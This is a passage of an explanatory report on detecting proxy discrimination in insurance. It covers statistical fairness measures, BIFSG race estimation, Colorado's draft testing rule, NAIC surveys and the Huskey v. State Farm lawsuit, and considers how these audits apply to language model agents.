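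The proxy effect of credit-based insurance scores may be small. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2007) estimated that the scores' effect as a proxy for race and ethnicity was 1.1 percent for African Americans and 0.7 percent for Hispanics. It concluded that relatively little of the scores' predictive power in its auto policy data was tied to race and ethnicity. Consumer groups objected to this interpretation. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accused the agency of downplaying its findings on racial impact. If the estimates still hold, an agent that uses the scores only as far as they predict claims would commit little proxy discrimination by race, but one that gives them several times that weight would widen the racial gap in premiums without support from the loss data.

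Predicting an outcome also differs from deciding what to do about it. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, separate questions of fact from questions of value for this reason. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) asks six models both what is likely to happen and what should happen in 697 scenarios with matched candidates. The models differed in how much their treatment of the candidates changed between the two questions. An agent might correctly predict more fraud in one area and still decline to investigate everyone who lives there. That restraint would count as an error if the agent were measured against a purely predictive reference.

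Claim payments should be judged against the insurance contract. *InsClaimBench* includes pairs of files that differ in one fact, to test whether a model updates only the judgments that depend on that fact. An auditor could use the same design to vary the claimant's address, which normally should not change the payment.

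## Statistical tests on an insurer's own decisions

Experiments with invented or altered files show how a model can behave, but an auditor has to analyze an insurer's own prices and decisions to find out how it has treated its actual customers. This is much easier when the insurer has recorded the prohibited characteristic. Many insurers record gender, but few record race.

### A Québec portfolio with known credit scores

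In the Québec study described earlier, Côté and colleagues knew every driver's credit score, the prohibited characteristic. About 40 percent of the insured vehicles were in the low-credit group. The researchers used the scores and 16 other variables to estimate the cost of at-fault damage claims, then calculated five prices for each customer. Three were the best-estimate, unawareness and discrimination-free prices. The other two were meant to equalize premiums between the credit groups, one by adjusting prices according to credit score and the other by approximating that result without using the score.

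Their main measure compares two of these prices for a customer with permitted data x:

proxy vulnerability(x) = unawareness price(x) − discrimination-free price(x)

A positive figure is the amount the customer would overpay if the insurer merely deleted credit scores and refitted its model.

The overcharges and discounts average about zero across the portfolio. Low-credit drivers would pay about $8 too much on average and the others about $5 too little, on an average premium of $191 (Canadian dollars). Most customers would get a small discount, but a minority would pay 15 to 30 percent too much. To find that minority, the researchers used a decision tree to sort customers into 16 segments by the permitted variables. The table shows the three segments with the largest overcharges and the two with the largest discounts.

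| Segment | Share of policies | Drivers with low credit | Average error in price | Error relative to the discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No property insurance, under 3 years' driving experience | 1.6% | 82% | +$68 | +14% |
| No property insurance, 3 to 5 years | 2.4% | 75% | +$46 | +12% |
| No property insurance, 5 to 10 years, at least one traffic violation | 1.5% | 70% | +$35 | +10% |
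| Property insurance, 30 years or more, no new-value coverage | 27.0% | 21% | −$9 | −7% |
| Property insurance, 30 years or more, new-value coverage | 11.2% | 18% | −$16 | −8% |

About a fifth of the drivers in the first segment have good credit but would be overcharged too, because they resemble drivers who don't. A map of the results showed high proxy vulnerability in some areas, including Montréal-Nord, where 42 percent of residents are immigrants. Deleting credit scores could therefore affect groups that the analysis did not measure.

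The study does not show that the partner insurer overcharged anyone. Insurers in Québec could lawfully use credit scores at the time, and the researchers analyzed a modified version of the insurer's prices to protect its formula. They also ignored the uncertainty in their cost estimates, which matters because few records contain a claim.

### Measures for a whole portfolio and for one customer

Supervisors often want a single figure for a whole company. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, propose two, both between 0 and 1. For a price π, permitted data X and prohibited characteristic D, demographic unfairness is the share of the variation in prices that lies between the groups' averages:

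UF(π) = Var(E[π | D]) / Var(π)

Their measure of proxy discrimination asks how far the prices are from the nearest set of prices that avoids it:

PD(π) = min E[(π(X) − c − Σ μ(X, d) × v(d))²] / Var(π)

Here μ(X, d) is the best-estimate price for a member of group d. The minimum is taken over a constant c and weights v(d). The weights are the same for every customer, are non-negative and sum to at most 1. Prices of this form include the discrimination-free price and versions of it that vary less between customers.

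In the earlier example with thefts in North, the unawareness prices are $660 and $440, each $110 from their average. The nearest prices without proxying are $600 and $500, so every customer's price is off by $60, and PD is 60²/110², or 0.30. Group 1 pays $616 on average and group 0 pays $484, each $66 from the overall average, so UF is 66²/110², or 0.36.

If the insurer switches to the discrimination-free prices, PD falls to zero and the gap between the groups shrinks from $132 to $60. UF stays at 0.36 because the variation in prices shrinks in the same proportion as the gap. A regulator who tracked only UF would see no improvement, so reports of UF should include the gap in dollars.

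The difference between a customer's price and the nearest price without proxying also measures proxying for individual customers. It is plus $60 in North and minus $60 in South. To find out which variables are responsible, Lindholm and colleagues divide PD among them using Shapley values, which come from game theory and average each variable's contribution over all possible orders of adding the variables.

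They applied these measures to real motor insurance data, with ethnicity as the protected characteristic, and found substantial proxy discrimination affecting one ethnic group. Mahony, summarizing the work for City St George's, University of London, writes that the model systematically quoted higher premiums to young drivers from one group, partly because of proxying. Mahony adds that a small effect across the portfolio can hide a large effect on a particular group, and that some variables reduced proxy discrimination.

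PD works on prices from any source, including a black box, as long as the auditor can estimate what members of each group cost. It would also detect a stereotype unrelated to cost. If everyone costs $500 and an agent adds $30 to prices in North, PD is 1, the maximum. But PD would also be 1 if the agent added $30 for red cars and they were equally common in both groups. A high PD shows that prices depart from costs, but the auditor still has to check whether the departures differ between groups.

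Abootalebi and colleagues also measure how much of a price's response to one variable comes from proxying. For two groups, they calculate the proxy effect of age as:

proxy effect = change in P(D = 1) per year of age × [μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)]

Suppose expected claims are $300 for a man and $200 for a woman, and the share of women among policyholders falls by 0.24 percentage points with each year of age. Ignoring gender then adds −0.0024 × (200 − 300), or 24 cents, to the premium per year of age. These numbers roughly match the French auto policies that Xin and Huang also used, where women's expected claims were about a third lower than men's. In those data, the proxy effect of age was much smaller than its direct effect. When Xin and Huang made the link between age and gender ten times stronger, the proxy effect grew about tenfold, but the direct effect was still larger.

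Their second portfolio, from a European insurer whose line of business is confidential, gave a similar result. They changed one rating factor at a time for 1,000 policyholders. The median direct effect was 9.6 percent of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24 percent. In one category, proxying narrowed the price difference between men and women. Gender may be a weak test, because the permitted data in these portfolios predicted it poorly. Abootalebi and colleagues warn against generalizing from gender and cite the stronger effects for ethnicity in motor insurance.

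### Estimating race with BIFSG

Most American insurers do not know their customers' race, so they would have to estimate it. BIFSG does this in three steps. It looks up the racial makeup of people with the customer's surname, adjusts the result for how common the first name is in each group, and adjusts it again for where members of each group live:

P(race | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race)

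Suppose there are only two groups, and 40 percent of people with a customer's surname are Black and 60 percent are White. The customer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in the customer's neighborhood. Multiplying these figures gives 0.4 × 2 × 3 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the customer's chance of being Black is 2.4 / (2.4 + 0.6), or 80 percent. The insurer can keep this probability or, more simply, put the customer in the most likely group, which treats an 80 percent chance as a certainty.

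The multiplication assumes that the three clues are unrelated within each racial group. If Black families in mostly White suburbs also choose different first names from other Black families, both clues will be misleading for the same people. Surnames can also be misleading, as when a White woman takes a Hispanic husband's name. The voter studies found that the older formula, which doesn't use first names, often labels Black people in wealthier neighborhoods as White, and wealth also affects insurance decisions. Côté and colleagues consider BIFSG helpful but not a substitute for recorded data.

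An estimate of race based partly on address causes a problem when the auditor is testing whether address is a proxy for race. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper on lending, warns that the usual corrections for errors in estimated race fail in this case. Because the estimate is calculated partly from the ZIP code, the test can find a stronger link between ZIP code and race than it would using people's actual race.

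### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance published its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data*, which it has not adopted. The draft would require life insurers to run a test built on BIFSG if they use ECDIS, or models built on it, in underwriting. Earlier tests of this kind mostly took place in lending, where regulators estimated borrowers' race during investigations. Colorado would instead have insurers test themselves continually, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains.

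The insurer first uses BIFSG to estimate whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or White. There is no category for Native Americans or for people of more than one race, and the draft sets no minimum probability for assigning someone to a group.

The insurer then fits a logistic regression to its approvals and denials:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × Black + b₂ × Hispanic + b₃ × Asian or Pacific Islander + controls

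This part of the test compares each group's probability of approval with that of White applicants. The insurer may control for policy type, face amount (the sum the policy pays at death), age, gender and tobacco use. This part ends unless at least one group's approval rate differs from that of White applicants by 5 percentage points or more, with a p-value below .05.

A similar test for premiums uses a linear regression of the price per $1,000 of coverage on estimated race and the same five controls. The insurer must continue testing if the difference is significant and the group's rate is at least 5 percent above the average for all policies.

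An insurer that exceeds either threshold must find the variables responsible. It fits one regression with every underwriting variable, traditional and external, and a second that adds estimated race, then compares the external variables' coefficients in the two. If a variable's coefficient differs, the draft treats that variable and the model that uses it as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must fix the problem immediately. The draft sets no tolerance for small differences.

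### How misclassification hides a gap

Suppose a life insurer approves 80 percent of White applicants and 72 percent of Black applicants, a true gap of 8 percentage points. BIFSG makes mistakes in both directions. The group it labels Black is 70 percent Black and 30 percent White, and the group it labels White is 90 percent White and 10 percent Black. The insurer will then measure these approval rates:

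- estimated Black group: 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 80 = 74.4 percent
- estimated White group: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 72 = 79.2 percent

The measured gap is 4.8 points, below the threshold of 5, so the insurer passes and never reaches the coefficient comparison. With these error rates, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.6. The true gap would therefore have to exceed 8.3 points before the insurer had to investigate further.

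The calculation assumes that Black applicants whom BIFSG labels White are approved at the same rate as other Black applicants, and likewise for White applicants whom it labels Black. This is doubtful if the Black applicants it labels White tend to be wealthier. Suppose the insurer approves 79 percent of those applicants and 70 percent of the Black applicants whom BIFSG labels correctly. If the estimated White group is four times as large as the estimated Black group, the true gap is 6.7 points and the measured gap is 6.9. Errors in estimated race can therefore make a gap look larger as well as smaller.

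An insurer could estimate the error rates by asking a sample of applicants for their race. If the errors were unrelated to approval, it could divide the measured gap by 0.6 to recover the true 8 points. A simpler precaution would be to lower the threshold, in this case to 3 points, because a true gap of 5 would appear as 3.

A small insurer can also pass because it has too few applicants for a gap in approval rates to be statistically significant. With 200 applicants in the estimated Black group, 5,000 in the estimated White group and approval rates around 80 percent, a gap of 5 percentage points has a p-value of about .08. The insurer would need no further testing, even though it would have no good evidence that it treats the groups equally.

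### Objections to the draft, and a flaw in its last step

Insurers argue that differences in risk can justify differences in outcome. The reinsurer Gen Re, for example, calls risk-based pricing crucial to private voluntary insurance. The draft's first regression is open to this objection because its five controls leave out almost everything a life insurer knows about an applicant's health. If one group has more heart disease, its approval rate may be lower even though the insurer treats equally healthy people equally. The later comparison includes the medical variables, so the draft's defenders can say the first regression is only a screen, but the insurer would still have gone through that comparison because of a gap it may be able to justify.

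The industry also complained that the draft was too prescriptive and left insurers little freedom in choosing their regressions. In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers presented its own alternative. But regulators have good reason to prescribe the regressions, because insurers that choose their own controls can keep adding variables until the gap disappears, and a regulator cannot compare results from companies that ran different tests.

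The coefficient comparison has a more basic flaw, because it uses the insurer's prices and never asks what customers cost. In the auto example, an insurer charges $660 in North and $440 in South. Group 1 pays 12 percent more than the overall average, so the insurer would have to compare coefficients. Its first regression gives:

price = 440 + 220 × North

When it adds group membership, it gets:

price = 440 + 220 × North + 0 × group

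The ZIP code already explains every price exactly, so accounting for group membership does not change the coefficient for North. The insurer passes even though $120 of the $220 comes from proxying. Pope and Sydnor's regression reveals the $120 because it models claims costs instead of prices. If the real pricing formula is more complicated than the regression, the coefficients will usually change slightly, sometimes for reasons unrelated to race. The draft counts any change as unfair discrimination, so an insurer that doesn't use proxies can fail.

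The usual statistics for such a comparison are also wrong. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* points out that standard practice treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. Suppose each coefficient has a standard error of $10. If the estimates were independent, their difference would have a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about $14, and a $5 shift would not be statistically significant. If their correlation is 0.99, the standard error of the difference is only about $1.40, and the same shift is highly significant.

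UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* describes how Fei Huang and Giles Hooker corrected this error in tests of 34 auto insurers in Illinois. They found a significant proxy effect at all 34 companies with the corrected formula, but at none with the usual one. When the researchers also allowed for a tolerance, 16 companies met both of their fairness criteria. Huang stressed that the data consisted of neighborhood averages and inferred demographics, so the exercise illustrates the method and does not show that any particular company discriminates.

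The results also show why statistical significance is a poor standard for compliance. It depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so a test can flag a trivial effect in a large sample and miss a serious one in a small sample. Huang recommends that regulators first define fairness, then set a tolerance and require insurers to show that any gap is within it. An insurer with only 200 applicants estimated to be Black could then no longer pass just because it had too little data. Huang also recommends testing final premiums, since insurers may adjust prices for customers' willingness to pay after estimating the cost of claims.

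### What carries over to a language model agent

Colorado's first regression would work almost unchanged on a language model agent's decisions, because it needs only those decisions, an estimate of each applicant's race and a few controls. If the agent answers inconsistently, the noise makes a racial gap harder to detect but does not create one on average.

An insurer could apply the same method to decisions that the draft does not cover. It could compare how often the agent asks each group for more documents, how long each group waits for payment, and how much each group receives relative to an independent estimate of the damage. For fraud referrals, it could compare how often investigators confirm fraud in each group. If they confirm it in 20 percent of referrals from South but 10 percent from North, the agent probably refers claimants from North on weaker evidence. These tests require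 the insurer to record each step, including those in applications that customers abandoned.

It also has to record which version of the model made each decision. The draft requires insurers to report the name and version of every model they test, which is sensible for agents that change several times a year. Suppose applications arrive evenly through the year, and an agent produces a gap of 10 points until it is replaced at the end of June by a version that produces none. The annual figures would show a gap of 5 points, which is wrong for both versions.

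The draft would exempt some agents from testing altogether. It defines "traditional underwriting factors", a term the act leaves undefined, to include everything applicants provide in answer to application questions, along with prescription history and certain driving and criminal records. This would strengthen the earlier argument that an agent that reads only the application needs no testing.

The coefficient comparison does not work for language model agents because it needs a complete list of variables. An agent may react to the wording of an email, a surname or something it looked up for only one applicant, and none of these has a coefficient. The methods of Lindholm and colleagues and of Abootalebi and colleagues have the same difficulty with free text as the discrimination-free price does.

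A related measure from Côté and colleagues is easier to use on an agent's quotes, at least for customers whose risk the insurer can describe with ordinary variables. It calculates how much weight a price implicitly gives to membership in group 1:

implied weight = (quote − μ(x, 0)) / (μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0))

In North, group 1 costs $700 and group 0 costs $500. A quote of $600 implies a weight of 0.5 on group 1's cost, which matches group 1's share of the whole portfolio. A quote of $660 implies 0.8, its share of customers in North, which is what proxying would produce. A quote of $720 implies 1.1 and exceeds either group's cost. A single unusual quote is weak evidence, because the agent may have noticed a real risk in the file, but a consistent pattern across many customers would be hard to explain that way.

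### Fitting a simpler model to the agent's decisions

An auditor who wants coefficients could fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the agent. The auditor collects the agent's quotes for many files and fits a regression that predicts them from ordinary variables such as ZIP code, credit band and vehicle. Testing the regression on new files shows how closely it matches the agent. In the hiring study described earlier, a weighted sum of candidates' characteristics explained 90 percent of the variation in a model's scores.

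A surrogate that explains 90 percent of the variance in an agent's quotes can still miss all of the discrimination. Suppose the quotes have a standard deviation of $100, and so a variance of 10,000. The surrogate leaves 1,000 of this unexplained. If two groups are equally large and the agent quotes one of them $30 more than the other on average, the gap contributes only 15², or 225, to the variance, so the unexplained part could contain all of it. To check for this, the auditor should compare the surrogate's errors between groups, using recorded or estimated race.

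A surrogate can also attribute a price difference to the wrong variable. Suppose the agent ignores the address but adds $30 to the quote when a name suggests membership in group 1. Group 1 makes up 80 percent of customers in North and 20 percent in South. A surrogate that includes the ZIP code but not the name will show that the agent charges (0.8 − 0.2) × 30 = $18 more in North. If the auditor adds group membership and the names indicate it perfectly, the estimated difference for ZIP code falls to zero and the one for group membership is the full $30. Under Colorado's rule, a ZIP code that counted as external data would then be the unfair variable, even though removing it from the agent's file would not change the quotes.

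The shift is still a useful warning because, if the surrogate is correctly specified, it means that the agent relies on something that is related to the group but missing from the list of variables. To find out what, the auditor can run the agent on test files that combine names and ZIP codes at random. In this example, the test would correctly attribute $30 to the name and nothing to the ZIP code.

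For this reason, a surrogate is better for deciding what to investigate than for proving that an agent complies with the law. Regulators should not accept a surrogate filed as the agent's rating formula, because it describes the agent's average behavior, and the agent could depart from it in any individual case.

### Changing the input before the agent reads it

Instead of testing decisions afterwards, an insurer could reduce what the input reveals about group membership. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, proposes a method for this. It starts with a test of proxy capacity, the extent to which someone could reconstruct a protected characteristic from a variable. The test looks for the value, or range of values, with the highest share of group members and flags the variable if that share reaches a threshold:

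T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all customers, not a price as it was above, and B is the strength of evidence that the insurer considers too revealing. If B is 19, the threshold is 95 percent for a group that makes up half of customers and about 83 percent for one that makes up a fifth. A fixed threshold of 95 percent would require much stronger evidence for small groups. The evidence would have to be about 32 times as strong for a group that makes up 3 percent of customers as for one that makes up half.

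In the auto example, group 1 makes up half of all customers and 80 percent of those in North, so living in North multiplies the odds of belonging to group 1 by 4. The ZIP code passes if B is 19 and fails if B is 3, the value Sharma uses with census data. The company chooses B, so it largely determines the result.

The test's main advantage over an ordinary correlation is that it finds narrow ranges of a variable's values that reveal group membership. In simulated data, Sharma created a variable for which the share of group members jumped only within a limited range. The variable's correlation with group membership stayed near 0.02, while the highest share of group members in any range rose to 91 percent. An insurer that screened variables by correlation would have kept this one. But like a guessing test, the test measures only whether a variable reveals membership.

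Insurers usually delete a variable that fails such a test and lose its predictive value. Sharma instead trains a second model to adjust it, using the customer's other data:

adjusted variable = original variable + correction(other variables)

Training rewards corrections that lower proxy capacity and penalizes large corrections. In simulations with a strongly predictive variable, every proxy passed the test after adjustment, and adjusting the variable preserved 68 to 90 percent of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost. In census data from California, the lowest levels of education revealed membership in the category "some other race". Adjustment cut the highest share from 29 percent to about 15 percent and kept roughly three quarters of the variable's contribution to predicting income.

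These results concern one variable at a time. Several variables can each pass the test and still together reveal the group, as a surname and a ZIP code might. None of the data came from insurance. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the technology.

Sharma also suggests, but has not tested, a way to apply the idea to language models. A classifier would estimate the probability that the writer of each input belongs to a protected group. If the probability were too high, another system would rewrite the text before it reached the model, removing references to the group or turning a dialect into standard English. This could help because the dialect experiments found that a model can treat people differently based on how they write, even when nobody mentions race.

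Rewriting a claimant's statement could be risky because the claimant's words are evidence. In African American English, "he be running that light" means that the other driver habitually runs the light. A system that rewrote this as "he was running that light" would turn a remark about a habit into an account of the crash. Sharma acknowledges that researchers have not extensively evaluated how faithfully such rewriting preserves meaning. Rewriting only the flagged statements would also alter testimony from some groups more often than testimony from others.

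An insurer that tried this would do better to rewrite every statement, keep the originals for human adjusters, and run the agent on both versions of a sample of claims. If a payment changed, either the wording had mattered or the rewriting had altered the facts, and a person would have to read both versions to tell which.

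## Court records, surveys and other evidence from insurers in practice

An insurer can run tests like these on its own files, but outsiders rarely see the files or the results. Most public evidence about how insurers use AI comes from regulators' meetings, industry surveys and lawsuits.

### How much the systems may decide

On August 14, 2026, Jim DeMarco, an insurance adviser at Microsoft, briefed state regulators on AI in the industry. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026), he said the most energy was currently going into guiding customer interactions and into straight-through underwriting, where software takes an application through to a decision. Similar automation of claims was advancing but incomplete, particularly for adverse decisions such as denials. Microsoft advises insurers to keep people involved in those decisions.

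"Energy" here means effort, so the remark does not show how many insurers have a working system. DeMarco's employer also sells AI to insurers, so his doubts are more informative than his enthusiasm. The uses he called proven were modest, such as processing documents, guiding underwriters and claims staff, and helping call centers. He said AI was not ready to provide judgment. A Boston Consulting Group report he cited ranked insurance second only to the technology industry in using AI, but near the bottom in scaling it up.

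His examples of AI acting alone were small. In 2023 AI processed a British claim for a stolen bicycle in two seconds, and in 2026 a small insurer in Spain sold a policy entirely through ChatGPT. When one auto insurer let AI take first reports of a loss, 35 percent of customers immediately asked for a human representative.

Claims managers seem to share Microsoft's caution. Insurance Insider's *Will State Farm's AI discrimination suit break the regulatory dam?* (November 2025) reports that many senior claims professionals were wary of automated denials, although loss adjusters already used AI to sort claims after major storms. The NAIC lists other uses in claims, including summarizing documents, assessing damage, detecting possible fraud and helping to set payments.

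The minutes do not name the auto insurer, and NAIC's surveys do not identify the companies behind their figures. This evidence therefore shows roughly what the industry automates, but not which American insurers have given which decisions to a language model agent.

### What insurers told NAIC

NAIC has published surveys of four lines of insurance. The percentages below include insurers that were only planning or exploring the use of AI.

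| Line | Date of report | Using, planning or exploring AI | Counts generalized linear models as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | December 2022 | 88% | No |
| Home | August 2023 | 70% | No |
| Life | December 2023 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | May 2025 | 92% | Yes |

The last column makes the lines of insurance hard to compare, because health insurers, unlike auto insurers, could count a conventional pricing formula as AI. The auto survey is also too old to provide much evidence about language models, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022.

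The health survey is the most detailed. Sixteen states sent it to insurers with more than $250 million in annual premiums or a significant share of a state market, and 93 companies responded. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* (DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues) reports that 84 percent were already using AI. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) breaks the answers down by task. The next table covers the 76 companies that sell individual health plans, and again includes those that were only planning or exploring AI use.

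| Task | Insurers, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| Reviewing requests for treatment in order to approve them | 52 |
| Detecting possible fraud and referring claims to investigators | 38 |
| Deciding automatically on claims that show no sign of fraud | 29 |
| Determining eligibility for benefits | 20 |
| Reviewing requests for treatment in order to deny them | 9 |

DeFrain and colleagues write in their summary that 12 percent of companies use AI to deny such requests. That figure seems to come from these nine insurers out of 76, some of which may not have started doing so. No insurer had put AI into production to calculate rating factors.

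Insurers are evidently much more willing to let AI approve a request than deny one, but a system that can only approve may still treat groups unequally. Suppose an agent immediately approves 80 percent of honest claims from South and 60 percent of those from North, and sends the rest to human adjusters, who eventually pay them all. The agent denies nobody, but honest claimants in North are twice as likely to have to wait for an adjuster.

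### Do a third of health insurers fail to test for bias?

*Tracking The Evolution Of AI Insurance Regulation In 2025*, by the law firm Fenwick, cites the health survey for the claim that nearly one-third of health insurers do not regularly test their models for bias or discrimination. Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* repeats the claim. In the NAIC's own figures, 25 of the 84 insurers that answered (30 percent) did not test the data used for modeling, and 21 (25 percent) did not test the outcomes of their algorithms.

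"Nearly a third" is therefore right for testing of the data but too high for testing of the outcomes, which matter more to customers. "Regularly" has no basis in the questions as Humphreys reports them, which cover only whether a company tests. An insurer that had tested one model once could truthfully answer yes, so the share that does not test regularly could be well above a third.

Insurers that say they test outcomes do not necessarily test for racial bias. Of the 84 companies, 63 say they test outcomes but only 32 use statistical methods to infer protected characteristics, so at least 31 must test outcomes without such estimates. Some health insurers have patients' race on file, but others may test only for traits they routinely record, such as age and sex. BIFSG was the most common method among the companies that estimate race.

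These are the companies' own descriptions of their practices. The states agreed not to use the answers to judge whether a company complied with the law, which gave insurers less reason to exaggerate. The three earlier surveys had no comparable questions on testing, so no such figures exist for auto insurers.

### Huskey v. State Farm

The best-known American lawsuit over racial bias in automated claims handling is more about delay and paperwork than denial. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in federal court in December 2022, and Riian Wynn, also Black, joined in March 2023. They want to represent other Black policyholders in the Midwest. Their law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, says in *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit* that they seek money and a court order requiring State Farm to monitor or audit its tools.

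*Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2023) sets out Huskey's and Wynn's allegations. Hail damaged Huskey's roof in June 2021. State Farm took almost four months to grant part of her claim, and she spoke with its employees 20 to 30 times. In March 2022 a storm tore the roof membrane off Wynn's townhouse and the three attached to it. A White neighbor in one of the attached townhouses also had a State Farm policy, suffered similar damage and filed a claim on the same day. Wynn alleges that State Farm asked her for more documents, estimates and inspections, took about three months longer to handle her claim and covered less of her costs.

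Wynn's comparison resembles a counterfactual audit because the two attached houses were similar, had the same insurer and went through the same storm. But it covers only one pair of homes, and the damage inside them may have differed in ways the complaint does not mention.

The plaintiffs blame software that State Farm has allegedly used since at least 2018 to predict fraud and to decide whether to pay a claim immediately or examine it further. They allege that its inputs correlate with race, or that it learned from historically biased housing and claims data. They also allege a feedback loop like the one in the earlier example of fraud investigations in North. In the complaint, they mention a system that searches the text of claims for signs of fraud, and products from the software companies Salesforce and Duck Creek, but they allege only that State Farm uses "these or similar tools".

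It also lists data that State Farm collects about policyholders, including their race. If the screening software had access to that field, it could discriminate by race without a proxy. But the list does not show which data the software uses.

### The survey of 800 homeowners

The plaintiffs' statistical evidence is a 2021 survey of 648 White and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states. According to NYU Law, the polling company YouGov conducted it with a center at the law school and the law firm Fairmark, both of which now represent the plaintiffs.

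| Experience with a claim | White | Black | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm processed the claim within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
| State Farm asked for additional materials | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| Three or more interactions with employees | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

The difference in paperwork is the strongest result. If the respondents were a simple random sample of claimants, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference would run from about 9 to 27 percentage points. The interval for the difference in speed would run from about 1 to 17 points, so the true gap could be trivial. The third result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

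State Farm (2023) called the survey's cutoffs "patently arbitrary" in its motion to dismiss. This is a fair concern about the results for speed and number of interactions, because someone who tries several cutoffs and reports the one with the largest gap will exaggerate the difference. It applies less to the paperwork result, which seems to come from a yes-or-no question. State Farm also objected that nothing indicated the survey controlled for anything except race, and the judge found no indication of whether it had.

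A single factor missing from the survey's controls could explain the paperwork gap, but it would have to be strongly related to both race and requests for paperwork. Suppose State Farm asked for more materials in 40 percent of simple claims and 70 percent of complex ones, regardless of race. To produce the survey's figures, 20 percent of White claimants and 80 percent of Black claimants would need to have had complex claims. Several smaller differences, such as in the age of the houses and the kind of damage, could together have the same effect.

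### What the survey can show about an unseen algorithm

Even if the two groups had filed identical claims, the survey could not separate the software's effect from that of the employees who use it. Suppose State Farm asks for more materials from every claimant the software flags and from some it does not flag. Two explanations would then fit the paperwork figures equally well.

| Explanation | Software flags, White | Software flags, Black | Requests to unflagged, White | Requests to unflagged, Black | Total requests, White | Total requests, Black |
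|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased software | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 46% | 64% |
| Biased adjusters | 10% | 10% | 40% | 60% | 46% | 64% |

In the first row, the software flags Black claimants four times as often, and the adjusters treat all unflagged claimants alike. In the second, the software flags both groups at the same rate, and the whole gap comes from the adjusters. State Farm's records could distinguish between the two if they show which claims the software flagged and someone can identify or estimate each claimant's race.

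Evidence for the first row would not prove proxy discrimination, because the software might be flagging a legitimate warning sign. To rule this out, an expert would have to examine the inputs or compare the groups' rates of confirmed fraud among flagged claims. Under the Fair Housing Act, the plaintiffs can win on disparate impact without showing which input acted as a proxy, but they must connect the disparity to a policy of State Farm's.

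The survey therefore gives good reason to investigate how claims are handled, but little indication of what to look for. It also relies on claimants' memories. The plaintiffs argue that it may understate the problem, because some Black policyholders may have abandoned their claims out of frustration with the process.

### The rulings, and State Farm's reply

In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall allowed one of the plaintiffs' three Fair Housing Act claims to proceed. She dismissed a claim that State Farm had made the plaintiffs' homes "unavailable", and another under a section that precedent had held not to cover insurers. The surviving claim concerns discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. She reasoned that homeowners insurance is such a service because lenders require it, and that it remains one after the buyer moves in. Because Illinois law also forbids insurers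 to discriminate by race, she did not accept at that stage that the McCarran-Ferguson Act blocked the claim.

Judge Kendall decided only that the plaintiffs had made a plausible case, not that State Farm had discriminated. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Kendall accepted that the survey plausibly showed a disparity, that the use of algorithmic tools was a sufficiently specific policy, and that the known tendency of such tools toward bias plausibly linked the two.

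State Farm denies the allegations. When Huskey sued, a spokesperson told Carrier Management, a trade publication, that the suit did not reflect the company's values and that State Farm was committed to treating all customers fairly and paying what it owed promptly. In court, State Farm argued that the plaintiffs had not identified any algorithm, explained how it was biased or shown that it had affected their own claims. *Joint Initial Status Report* (Huskey and Wynn, 2023), which the plaintiffs and State Farm filed together, records the company's more specific defense that it did not screen either woman's claim for fraud. If this is true, a fraud score cannot explain their delays, although software that sorts claims by complexity still might.

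State Farm next sought to limit the first phase of discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to machine learning and artificial intelligence. In a February 2024 order, listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a magistrate judge found this too narrow because other algorithms can also sort claims. He noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools first and left data on all customers' claims for a second phase.

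In April 2024 the court paused the plaintiffs' subpoenas to seven outside companies, including Duck Creek and Salesforce, while it considered State Farm's request for a protective order. The judge granted the order in January 2025 and mostly denied the plaintiffs' request to force State Farm to disclose more (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025).

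Insurance Insider wrote in November 2025 that the case was close to trial. That looks optimistic, since the parties were still arguing about the first phase in January of that year. According to the Clearinghouse's most recent summary, dated February 19, 2026, discovery is continuing and the class action is pending, with no winner listed. More than three years after Huskey sued, the court had made no finding about whether an algorithm treated Black claimants differently.

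### Suits over denials by health insurers

Lawsuits against Cigna, Humana and UnitedHealth allege, according to Bailey, that the insurers' algorithms denied thousands of claims instantly, without meaningful human oversight. The central issues are whether the denials were correct and whether a qualified person reviewed them. A system that wrongly denied the same share of valid claims in every group would harm patients without discriminating between groups. The suits are evidence about how much authority insurers may have given to algorithms, but they do not establish discrimination by group.

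### Why a lack of documented cases proves little

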